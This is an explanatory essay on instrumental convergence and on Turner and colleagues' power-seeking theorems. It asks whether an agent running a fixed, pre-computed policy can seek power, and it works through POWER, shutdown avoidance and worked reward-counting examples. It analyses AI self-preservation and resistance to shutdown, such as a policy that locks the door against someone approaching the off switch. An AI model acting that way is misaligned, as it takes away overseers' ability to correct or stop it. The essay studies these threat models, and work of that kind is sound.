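# Whether a fixed AI agent can seek power, and how optimisation before deployment differs from task execution

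## Policies, goals and the two stages of an agent's life

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals. For example, a machine that plays chess and a machine that calculates the digits of pi have different goals, but neither can achieve its goal if it is switched off. If the thesis is true, people can predict some things about an artificial intelligence (AI) system, including unwelcome ones, without knowing its goals. The argument that power-seeking AI endangers humanity rests on a strong version of the thesis, as Thorstad (2026) shows in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

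Several researchers have tried to formalise the thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists four papers with "power-seeking theorems", published between 2016 and 2023. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that in many environments, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals. Their results concern optimal policies. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. It is optimal for a goal if no other policy achieves that goal better.

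A person or process has to find such a policy, and can do so entirely before the agent does anything. The agent then only has to follow the policy, as a clerk can follow a manual without knowing its purpose. But if all the optimisation happened before the agent started work, it is unclear what the agent does afterwards that could count as seeking power, or seeking anything.

### States, actions and rewards

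The theorems use a standard model of decision-making called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there. Turner and colleagues start with only these parts, which they call a rewardless Markov decision process. This lets them hold the environment constant while they vary the goal. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions.

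Take a very small environment. The agent begins in a state called the start, where it can go left or right. Left leads to state A, which is permanent: whatever the agent does there, it stays there. Right leads to a hall, and from the hall the agent can enter state B or state C, both permanent as well. (Turner and colleagues call a permanent state "terminal", and note that models of an agent's task often represent shutdown by one.)

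In this framework, a goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and is used to score policies. Suppose A has reward 0.6, B has 1, C has 0.2, and the start and the hall have 0. The agent collects the reward of its current state at every time step, forever.

An endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so the usual practice is to give later rewards less weight. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward by γ for each step of delay, and the value of a policy is the expected total

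r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the beginning, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. In the small environment, going left is worth 0.6γ/(1 − γ). Going right and then into B is worth γ²/(1 − γ), because the agent arrives one step later but at a better place. Right is therefore the better choice exactly when γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5 the two values are 0.6 for left and 0.5 for right; at γ = 0.9 they are 5.4 and 8.1. The same reward function can thus recommend different actions to a patient and an impatient agent.

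It is simpler to leave this complication out and let only the long-run average reward count, which corresponds to the limit as γ approaches 1. The agent passes through the start and the hall once at most, so over an endless run their rewards make no difference. A policy's score is then just the reward of the permanent state where the agent ends up. Turner and colleagues work with policies that prescribe one definite action for each state and do not change over time. With two real choices and two options in each, the example has four of them:

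| At the start | In the hall | Trajectory | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | enter B | start, A, A, A … | 0.6 |
| left | enter C | start, A, A, A … | 0.6 |
| right | enter B | start, hall, B, B … | 1 |
| right | enter C | start, hall, C, C … | 0.2 |

The table shows that going right and then into B is optimal. An observer who sees the agent go left can't tell which of the two left-going policies it has, because both produce the same trajectory and would differ only if something put the agent in the hall. An observer also can't work out the exact rewards from the optimal policy, since every reward function that gives B the highest reward has this same optimal policy.

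### Training, deployment and frozen weights

Anyone can find the best of four policies by checking them all, but a modern AI system has far too many possible policies to check. Its policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the process that adjusts them. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm such as stochastic gradient descent changes the weights in small steps to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Deployment is the stage when people use the system. If nobody changes the weights from then on, the weights are frozen.

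This division into two stages is a common modelling choice. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) assume that developers first train a large model to predict data, then refine it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and then stop training. They assume this "for the sake of simplicity", because it lets them describe clearly what happens when a finished policy is used in settings absent from its training. Developers can also keep training a system during use, a case that Ngo and colleagues treat separately.

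Training and exact calculation are both kinds of pre-deployment optimisation that turn a goal or reward function into a policy. Exact calculation guarantees a policy that is optimal for the reward function, whereas training produces whatever policy the adjusted weights compute, which may not be optimal. Turner and colleagues concede that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to such non-optimal policies, but their theorems do not cover those policies.

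### The thesis in words

The informal thesis is older than these theorems and was about a different sort of agent. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. They would also turn their goals into explicit utility functions, which are numerical rankings of outcomes, and guard those functions against change.

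Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess when you are off, then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off. Here "should" means that this course of action serves the goal. Whether a particular machine will take it depends on whether something in the machine, or in its history, ties its behaviour to what serves the goal.

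In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The systems in the lecture plan at the moment of action, since they can model the future effects of their actions and reason about them. When they face a barrier, they look for a way round it. For example, a system that cannot alter its own code might build a proxy agent to carry out the altered computation.

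A good part of the lecture also depends on self-modification. Omohundro expected AI systems to converge on one architecture through learning and self-improvement, as each system examined its own structure and removed its irrationalities. An agent with frozen weights does not rewrite itself in this way, so that part of the argument does not apply to it unless it can build a proxy. The arguments about shutdown and resources still apply, because they require only that the agent's actions depend on what leads to what.

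Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and stated it more carefully. He wrote that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. The reasoning about self-preservation is typical. If an agent's goal extends into the future, then in many scenarios the agent could act to further that goal later, provided that it still exists. It therefore has a reason to stay in existence, even if it places no value on its own survival.

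Bostrom attached conditions to nearly all of this. An agent that can't easily gather and use resources may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. One with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence, and software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any single copy. He also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return helps most people achieve most of their aims by keeping them out of trouble, and they file for that reason, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

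Bostrom's version depends heavily on agents recognising their instrumental reasons. He claims that certain things help with most goals, and predicts that many agents will therefore pursue them. Intelligence connects the claim to the prediction. He used the word to mean skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", and expected a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons and act on them. If agents don't recognise these reasons, the claim about usefulness may still be true, but the prediction needs some other support. Selection before deployment is the obvious candidate, because a process that keeps whatever works may produce behaviour that fits the reasons in an agent that has never considered them.

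Even for agents that do reason about means, it is disputed how much these arguments establish. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* distinguishes three versions of instrumental convergence that differ in strength, and proves that no convergent aim, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face. Where options are unranked, knowing that the agent pursues power does not help predict its choice. Thorstad goes further and argues that neither the leading informal defence nor the theorems establish the thesis in the form that the argument about existential risk needs.

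### From a goal to a trajectory

For an agent that goes through a separate stage of optimisation, the order of events is as follows:

goal parameter → pre-deployment optimisation → policy

policy + environment → trajectory

The goal parameter is whatever specifies the optimisation target, such as a reward function. Optimisation uses it to select a policy. Execution runs that policy in its environment and produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The goal is not an input to execution, so it affects the trajectory only through the policy it helped to select.

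In the small environment, a programmer compares the four policies and finds that going right and then into B scores highest. She installs that policy as a table with two entries: at the start, go right; in the hall, enter B. Then she deletes the reward function. The agent goes right, reaches the hall and enters B. It never compares B with A and has no means of doing so. Yet it went to the hall, the one place from which it could still reach two different permanent states, because the programmer had found that this route led to the highest reward.

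The programmer's search selected this policy because 1 is more than 0.6, and the policy takes the agent through the hall, but the agent did not weigh A against B. The search, the behaviour and the inner workings are separate matters, so an observer who has established a fact about one still has to examine the others.

PlaNet, which Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration, chooses its actions using three learned models, which estimate the present state, predict the next state and estimate reward. At every step it generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the expected reward and refines its plan accordingly. This comparison of possible courses of action during execution is called run-time planning, and it continues even if all three models are frozen. If PlaNet were placed at the start with accurate models, it would go right because it predicts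 more reward in B than in A, and its trajectory would be identical to that of the agent with the two-entry table. A system can therefore stop learning altogether and still do some optimising at execution, so the puzzle applies in its pure form only to the agent with the table.

"Fixed" can therefore describe different things. A fixed list of actions ("right, then enter B") runs in the same order whatever happens, so an agent that starts in the hall begins with an instruction meant for somewhere else. A fixed policy has an entry for the hall that sends the agent into B. Fixed weights allow behaviour to vary even more, because a network's output depends on everything in its input, which may include a record of earlier events. Two copies of the same network can choose different doors from the same hall if only one has a note in its input about what lies behind B.

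## How the theorem on optimal policies separates choosing from acting

Turner and colleagues study policies that are tables of the kind the programmer installed. In their theorems, they compare these tables before any agent runs one. They first describe where each policy would take the agent, then score those descriptions with a reward function, and finally count the reward functions that favour each action.

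### Scoring a policy before it runs

A policy's state visit distribution lists how much time the agent will spend in each state, with a visit at step t counting γᵗ. For a policy π that starts in state s, it is

f(π, s) = Σ γᵗ E[e(sₜ)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here sₜ is the state at step t, e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 for that state and a 0 for every other, and E takes the average over any randomness in the environment. In the small environment, both left-going policies produce the same trajectory, so the four policies have only three visit distributions from the start:

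| Policy | start | hall | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | γ/(1 − γ) | 0 | 0 |
| right, then B | 1 | γ | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) | 0 |
| right, then C | 1 | γ | 0 | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) |

A policy's value is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward of the corresponding state. The rows depend only on the policies and the environment's dynamics, so the programmer can calculate them once and reuse them for any reward function.

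Turner and colleagues treat these rows as the agent's options. The agent has three options at the start, two in the hall and one in A. They call a row dominated if no reward function makes it the single best choice, and they set dominated rows aside. For example, an agent that can stay forever in either of two neighbouring states can also alternate between them, but alternating is never strictly better than staying in the better one.

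For a reward function R and a discount rate γ, the optimal policy set contains every policy that achieves the highest possible value from every state, including states the agent will never visit. With rewards of 0.6, 1 and 0.2 for A, B and C and γ = 0.5, the only optimal policy is to go left at the start and enter B from the hall. A policy that goes left but would enter C from the hall has the same value from the start, but it is not optimal because it would do worse if something put the agent in the hall.

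Someone who doesn't know the reward function can still ask how likely an action is to be optimal. Suppose a reward function is drawn at random from a distribution D. The optimality probability of action a in state s, written P(s, a, γ), is the probability that at least one optimal policy for that reward function takes a in s. If D gives each state an independent reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only the long-run average counts, then A, B and C are equally likely to have the highest reward, so right is optimal with probability 2/3. If γ is close to 0, only the next state matters. A and the hall are equally likely to have the higher reward, so the probability falls to 1/2.

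This probability measures uncertainty about the goal, not randomness in the agent's behaviour. The agent follows a fixed table, so it either always goes right or never does. If the reward function is known, an action's optimality probability is either 0 or 1, and two actions tied for best both have probability 1.

### What "most reward functions" means

Optimality probability depends on the choice of distribution over reward functions. If the distribution contains only reward functions with a high reward for A, for example, left is certain to be optimal. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim that holds for any starting distribution, so they compared each reward function with its permutations.

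Take the rewards 10, 5 and 0, and assign them to A, B and C in every possible order. If only average reward counts, the results are:

| Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Optimal action at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Right is optimal in four of the six cases. The set of all permutations of a reward function is its orbit. The full orbit also moves rewards to and from the start and the hall. If those two states originally have reward 0, there are 20 ways to distribute 10, 5, 0, 0 and 0 over the five states. Right is the only optimal action in 12 of them, and left in 6. In the other 2, A, B and C all have reward 0, so it makes no difference where the agent goes.

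Turner and colleagues describe this count as a vote among the members of the orbit. Distributions over reward functions have orbits too, and a known reward function is just a distribution that puts all its probability on one member. For two quantities f₁ and f₂ that depend on the distribution, they write

f₁ ≥ₘₒₛₜ f₂

when, in the orbit of every distribution, the cases with f₁ > f₂ are at least as numerous as the cases with f₁ < f₂. Ties count for neither side. "Most" is thus weaker than in ordinary English, because an even split is enough. Several of the results add that the reverse statement is false, which means that at least one orbit has a strict majority.

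Finding one permutation that turns every vote for left into a vote for right is enough to prove a statement of this kind. In the small environment, swapping the rewards of A and B does this. If left is strictly better, A has a higher reward than both B and C. After the swap, B has the highest reward, so right is strictly better. Different votes for left become different votes for right, so there are at least as many votes for right as for left. In the table above, the swap turns the first row into the third and the second row into the fifth. It turns the fourth and sixth rows into each other. Both are votes for right that no vote for left matches, and they exist because going right lets the agent reach C as well as B.

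### The three results and their conditions

Proposition 6.9 concerns a choice between two actions, a and a′, in a state s. One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if swapping pairs of states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. The proposition's main condition is that the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after a′. If, in addition, the agent can reach the states behind a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions in s (or an action with the same effect), then for every γ from 0 to 1

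P(s, a, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(s, a′, γ).

The second condition rules out a third action that leads to the same states, because the swap would change that action's value too and might make it better than both a and a′. The proposition also shows that, if the agent cannot return to s after a′, then a tends to lead to states with more POWER, which measures how well an agent could do from a state on average over many goals. Both statements are strict if a offers a non-dominated option outside the copy. Turner and colleagues apply the proposition to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately strictly reduces what the robot can still do, so optimal policies tend to avoid it.

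The small environment does not meet the main condition. Going left takes the agent directly to A, while going right takes it through the hall first, and relabelling states cannot remove that extra step. Adding a corridor between the start and A would fix this. Swapping the corridor with the hall and A with B would then turn the path to A into the path to B, and the proposition would apply at every discount rate.

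Without the corridor, the conclusion can fail. With γ = 0.5, and leaving out the reward of the start, which all policies receive, left is worth the reward of A, and right is worth half the reward of the hall plus half the better reward of B and C. There are 60 ways to distribute the rewards 0, 0, 8, 10 and 11 over the five states. Left is optimal in 32 of them and right in 28, even though right leaves more permanent states within reach.

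The other two results avoid this problem by considering only average reward. They use recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. The small environment has three, since the agent spends all of its time in A, B or C. Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these distributions, X and Y, both available from state s. Suppose that X contains a copy of Y, and that none of the remaining non-dominated distributions includes a state that appears in X or Y. Then

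P(X, average) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(Y, average),

where each side is the probability that some average-optimal policy ends up in that set. If X has a non-dominated member outside the copy, the reverse statement is false. In the example, let X contain "always B" and "always C", and let Y contain "always A". The swap of A and B provides the copy, C is left over, and no other distributions remain. The theorem therefore gives the result that the table showed by counting.

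Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state x where the agent can stay forever. If there is at least one other such state that a policy can be sure of reaching, then

P(all distributions except "always x", average) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P("always x", average),

and if there are at least two others, the reverse is false.

### Why shutdown loses the vote

Suppose A is shutdown. The corollary applies because shutdown is permanent and the agent can also end up in B or C, so average-optimal policies tend to end up somewhere other than A. Since the agent can't leave A, ending up elsewhere requires never entering it.

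The corollary also applies to B, which has the highest reward in only two of the six assignments. For any single permanent state, optimal policies tend to end up in one of the others instead. The result matters for shutdown, state A, for two further reasons. First, an agent can't pass through shutdown on its way elsewhere, so a tendency not to stay there is also a tendency not to go there. This isn't true of most states. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Optimal policies tend not to leave it idling there, but may well send it across that spot. Second, the left branch leads only to A, so avoiding A determines the agent's first move, while avoiding B doesn't.

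The more places the agent could otherwise end up in, the larger the majority can be. If ten different rewards are assigned to ten permanent states, one of which is shutdown, then shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of the assignments. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but dropping the usual score. In their example, if the player goes left, a ghost kills them at once and the game enters a "game over" state. In other directions, the player can reach thousands of recurrent state distributions. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though hardly any of them resemble the real score.

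Theorem 6.13 determines where the agent ends up, but it determines the route only when the actions lead to separate sets of final states, as they do at the start of the small environment. Turner and colleagues also show that it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek power. They construct an environment where going to the state with more POWER is usually a detour. With independent uniform rewards, the action that leads there is optimal with probability 1/3, and the other action with probability 2/3.

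### Where the two stages enter

Suppose six programmers each take one row of the table of rewards, calculate an optimal policy from it, install the policy in an agent and delete the reward function. When the agents run, four go right and two go left, and each will do the same on every later run in the same environment. The four-to-two majority is a fact about the programmers' inputs, and it can't be found by examining a single agent. An agent that goes right does so because its own programmer's rewards favoured B or C, and the other five assignments had no influence on it.

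The reward function, its orbit and the optimal policy set all belong to pre-deployment optimisation. Execution adds only the environment's dynamics, the facts about which action leads to which state. The programmers also need these dynamics before deployment to calculate the visit distributions, which is how the theorem connects the two stages. In the example, the extra room behind the hall gives going right its majority in the count, and an agent can enter that same room during execution.

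The definitions do not refer to what happens inside the agent, so an agent can satisfy the theorem without having any beliefs about shutdown. Suppose one state is a person walking towards the off switch and one action is locking the door. Optimisation may then produce a table that pairs this state with this action. An agent that follows the table will resist shutdown even if it has no representation of what the switch does.

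### Why nothing is lost by choosing in advance

Under the theorem's assumptions, a table of actions filled in before the agent started is exactly as good as a fresh decision at each step. The reason is Richard Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever state an optimal policy has led to, the rest of the policy is optimal from there.

The principle follows from the way that values build on one another. The best value available from a state s satisfies

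V(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′,

where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after action a. The value of the next state has to be part of the comparison because the best immediate reward may lead somewhere bad. *MDPs and the Bellman equation intuitively explained* gives the example of a taxi driver who works between three towns and must sometimes turn down the most profitable trip to get a better one later.

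With the original rewards of 0.6, 1 and 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the permanent states A, B and C are worth 6, 10 and 2. The hall is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the start is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, since 9 is more than the 6 available on the left. If the agent recalculates when it reaches the hall, it compares 9 for entering B with 1.8 for entering C and enters B, as the table already specified. If some continuation from the hall were worth 10 rather than 9, the programmer could have put it in the table from the beginning and raised the value of the start to 9, so her policy would not have been optimal.

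Turner and colleagues use the standard result that policies that change over time can't achieve a higher value in such an environment than policies that stay the same. This follows from the Markov property, under which the agent gains nothing by remembering how it reached its present state.

All of this requires the later calculation to use the same reward function, a correct model of the environment and exponential discounting, which means a constant γ. With a constant γ, the weights of all future rewards grow by the same factor as time passes, so their ranking stays the same. Other ways of discounting can change the ranking. Suppose a reward that is t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t), and the agent can have 6 units at step 10 or 10 units at step 11. At step 0 these are worth about 0.55 and 0.83, so the agent plans to wait for the larger reward. At step 10 they are worth 6 and 5, so an agent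 that recalculates will take the smaller one.

The equivalence also fails when the goal changes. If the designers raise the reward of C to 2 while the agent is in the hall, an agent that plans with the new rewards enters C, while one that follows the old table enters B. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes designing an agent as a repeated exchange in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent computes and follows an optimal policy for it, and the designers then correct the reward function. An agent that follows a fixed table does not compute a new policy after the correction. Even an agent that replans may do so too late. For example, a factory robot may already have broken expensive equipment when its designers notice their mistake.

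An incorrect model has a similar effect. Suppose the programmer believed that the door to B always works, when it actually sends the agent to C nine times out of ten. Going right and trying for B then gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is less than the 0.6 available in A. An agent that learned this at the start and replanned would go left, while the table would still send it right. The programmer's calculation also leaves out any situation she did not foresee, such as a third door. The table may have no entry for it, and Bellman's principle guarantees nothing about what the agent does there.

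When the conditions hold, an agent that follows a table and an agent that replans at every step achieve the same value, and they can choose different actions only where those actions are tied. The theorem therefore applies to both, and an observer can't use it to tell them apart. In his dissertation, Turner argues that most objectives give a higher score to plans that avoid shutdown, and that an AI smarter than any human would consider attempts to shut it down and prepare for them. The first claim extends the theorems to a real system. The second assumes that the agent does its own planning, and the theorems don't establish whether it does.

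### The limits of the proofs

The theorems assume finitely many states, exactly optimal policies, and an agent that observes its state completely. Real tasks seldom meet these conditions. A robot with a camera cannot see behind a wall, so two states may look the same to it and lead it to take the same action. Random events can also be irregular enough that no relabelling of states turns one set of options into an exact copy of another. Turner and colleagues do not cover environments that are only "almost similar", which they leave to future work.

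The shutdown results, Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14, are also restricted to average reward. Turner and colleagues do not prove corresponding results about which actions are optimal when γ is merely close to 1. They conjecture that optimal policies with such discount rates tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they don't yet formally understand when or why policies that seek POWER would disempower others. The small environment has no other agents, and the theorems do not require any.

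### Does the result depend on how the states are drawn?

The vote counts reward functions, which assign numbers to states, so the result depends on what counts as a separate state. Suppose A is really three permanent states, A₁, A₂ and A₃, and an agent that goes left can choose between them. There are now five places to end up. If their rewards are all different, the highest is on the left in three-fifths of the assignments, so left wins the vote.

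Turner's *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* quotes an objection of this kind from a commenter called ofer. In his example, a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, no two courses of action lead to the same state, because the blog differs. The environment becomes a tree in which every point has the same number of branches, and every state has equal POWER. The vote is also tied, because the part of the tree after "left" has the same shape as the part after "right", so swapping them turns every vote for one into a vote for the other. On this view, the modeller can make the tendency appear or disappear with a decision that has no practical significance.

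Turner once agreed but later changed his mind. In *MDPs are not subjective*, he argues that the agent's design and the environment's dynamics determine the model. A policy takes an encoded observation and outputs an encoded action. If the next observation depends only on the present observation and the action, these encodings fix the states, and nobody is free to add more. Turner again uses Pac-Man as his example. He says it is false that the "game over" screen is secretly five googolplex different states, and that this can be checked by looking at the encoding. He accepts that if it were true, most reward functions really would favour dying at once.

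For a given encoding, the count has a definite result, which answers the charge that the modeller can imagine whatever states suit the conclusion. But the encoding is a design decision made before optimisation begins, and two designers could encode the same robot in the same room differently. Suppose one includes a log of the robot's actions that continues after shutdown, and the other does not. If both choose a reward function that ignores the log, their robots have the same optimal behaviour. The majorities still differ, because the first designer's orbit includes a vast number of reward functions that depend on the log. The tree also depends on the log continuing to record the robot's choices after shutdown. If shutdown prevents those choices from having any further effect, even on the log, it is a dead end again, and the argument from the vote applies as before.

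## What the formal measure of power says about a policy that cannot change

Turner and colleagues call an action power-seeking if it leads to states with more POWER, so whether a fixed agent can seek power in their sense depends on what POWER measures. They start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal as a reward function, and the best value attainable from a state measures how well an agent there could achieve that goal. POWER averages this value over many reward functions.

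### The definition, term by term

Let D be a distribution over reward functions, with rewards that stay within some finite range. For a state s and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from D, V\*(s) is the value of the best policy for R from s, and E is the average over the draws. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. The visit weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Without the first visit, they add up to γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the sum 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards the agent collects from the next step onwards if it follows the best policy for each R. For γ = 0 and γ = 1, Turner and colleagues take limits.

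Suppose every state in the small environment has an independent reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in A can only stay there, so A has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw. From the hall, the best policy enters whichever of B and C has the higher reward, so the hall has POWER 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Neither value depends on γ. The start has POWER 2/3 + γ²/12, which rises towards 3/4 as γ approaches 1, because a very patient agent can pick the best of A, B and C.

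By definition, action a seeks more POWER than action a′ if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER as those that a′ leads to. Going right leads to a POWER of 2/3 and going left to 1/2, so going right seeks more POWER. The definition compares the two actions only with each other, not with the agent's current state. A patient agent that goes right therefore counts as seeking POWER even though its POWER falls from close to 3/4 to 2/3. Because the inequality allows ties, entering B and entering C, which lead to equal POWER, each count as seeking more POWER than the other.

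Which action counts as power-seeking also depends on D. If D contains only the reward function that gives 1 to A and 0 to everything else, A has POWER 1 and the hall has POWER 0, so going left is the power-seeking action.

### One policy in place of the best policy

The formula draws a reward function first and then finds the best policy for it. Each draw gets its own policy. For a simple case, let D consist of the six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to A, B and C, all equally likely. The last two columns show what an agent in the hall receives per step in the long run:

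| A | B | C | Best policy for this row | Always enter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| **Average** | | | **8.3** | **5** |

The best policy enters B in three rows and C in the other three. An agent with "enter B" in its table enters B in all six, for an average reward of 5. A has the same average reward, so by this measure the hall is no better than A for this agent.

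Turner and colleagues do not state this as a general result about fixed policies, but it follows from their definitions in a few lines. Let π be any policy that does not depend on R. Let w(s′) be the share of the normalised visit weight that falls on state s′, from the next step onwards, when an agent follows π from s. These shares add up to 1. With π in place of the best policy, the formula becomes

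E[Σ w(s′) R(s′)] = Σ w(s′) E[R(s′)] = m Σ w(s′) = m

The first step works because the shares are the same for every R. The second step assumes only that every state has the same mean reward, m, so the rewards need not be independent or uniform. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, the result is 1/2 in every state and at every discount rate.

In his dissertation, Turner proves that if rewards are independent and identically distributed, no state can have POWER below the mean reward, m. If the distribution is also continuous and γ is strictly between 0 and 1, only states with a single possible visit distribution have POWER this low. In every state, the agent with the table therefore scores the same as an agent with no choices would. Turner also gives a formula for corridors, in which the agent must take ℓ steps before it reaches a real choice. A corridor that leads to a state with POWER P has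 POWER (1 − γ^ℓ)m + γ^ℓP. As the corridor gets longer, this value approaches m, which is what a fixed policy that ignores the reward function scores.

If states have different mean rewards, the fixed policy's score is the weighted average of the means for the states it visits. Suppose B has a mean reward of 0.9 and all other states have 0.5. An agent that always enters B from the hall then scores 0.9 in the hall and 0.5 in A. The hall scores higher only because the policy leads from there to B. Adding a third door to the hall would not change the agent's score, whereas it would raise the hall's POWER from 2/3 to 3/4 if all rewards were drawn from the same uniform distribution.

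The agent still does well at the goal its programmer had in mind. For the original rewards of 0.6, 1 and 0.2, it receives 1 from the hall onwards. It does no better than chance only when someone scores it on goals that played no part in selecting its policy.

### Algorithms that fall short of the optimum

Agents that can change but have limited knowledge raise a related problem. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they therefore replace the optimal policy with the output of a function called pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns roughly the best policy the agent knows about. POWER relative to pol is the average normalised value that these policies achieve. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

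Their example has a junction with an astronomically large number of actions. Half of them lead left, to a place from which half the actions lead to state 1 and half to state 2. The rest lead right, to a place where one action leads to state 3, one to state 4, and all the others to state 5. An agent that learns by trying actions in a simulator will soon find states 1, 2 and 5, but it will almost certainly never find 3 or 4. With uniform rewards, and counting only the long-run average, POWER relative to pol comes out as follows:

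| What the agent knows | At the junction | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| how to reach 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that knows how to reach three of the states gains more usable options by going left, although ordinary POWER is higher on the right. The random agent's policy is the same for every reward function, so the agent is a special case of the derivation above and scores 1/2 everywhere.

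A simpler measure leaves out both adjustments and averages the total discounted reward that an algorithm's policies achieve. An algorithm that returns the same policy for every reward function scores m/(1 − γ) in every state, so the hall and A get the same score on this measure too.

How such a measure scores the agent with the table depends on what pol describes. If it describes how the agent itself responds to a new reward function, pol is constant, and the agent scores 1/2 everywhere. If it describes the programmer's procedure of comparing policies and installing the best one, the hall scores 2/3. But she, not the agent, carries out that procedure, and it helps in the hall only if she can still change the table when the agent is there.

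### Who can use the extra options

The claim that this agent seeks power by going right can mean two things. As a description of the action, it is true, because the hall has more POWER than A. The definition of a power-seeking action does not depend on why the agent takes it or what it will do next, so even an agent that chose its direction by tossing a coin would take the power-seeking action half the time.

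The claim is much weaker if it is read as saying that the agent gains an advantage. The agent will enter B, so the door to C makes no difference to what it does. The door is useful to the programmer if she changes her mind while the agent is in the hall, and equally useful to a thief who gets hold of the agent there and rewrites its table.

We say that a person who would never choose to steal is still able to, because she would probably succeed if she decided to. The same is not true of the agent, even though its wheels could carry it through either door, because nothing in its table corresponds to deciding. For the agent to end up in C, someone has to change an entry. POWER correctly reflects that both doors are open, but this is a fact about the building. It becomes an ability to achieve a range of goals only when combined with something that can turn different goals into different actions.

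### An agent that takes new instructions

If the extra options are useful only to someone who can redirect the agent, their value should depend on whether and when redirection happens. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study a game in which this can be checked exactly. An assistant must act without knowing the reward function until a human reveals it at some random time t, and from then on the assistant follows an optimal policy for it. They compare the uninformed assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who does well to wait somewhere convenient for many likely customers.

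They prove that the assistant's expected normalised value is

(1 − γ) E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ)]

where R̄(s) is the mean reward of state s. The first part is what the assistant collects while it waits. The second is its ability to pursue whatever goal it then receives, and this ability is exactly the POWER of the state where the message reaches it. If all states have the same mean reward, the first part is the same for every policy, and the assistant does best by maximising the second.

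In the small environment with uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the values are:

| When the assistant learns the goal | It went left | It went right |
|---|---|---|
| after one step, in A or the hall | 0.5 | 0.635 |
| after two steps | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| never | 0.5 | 0.5 |

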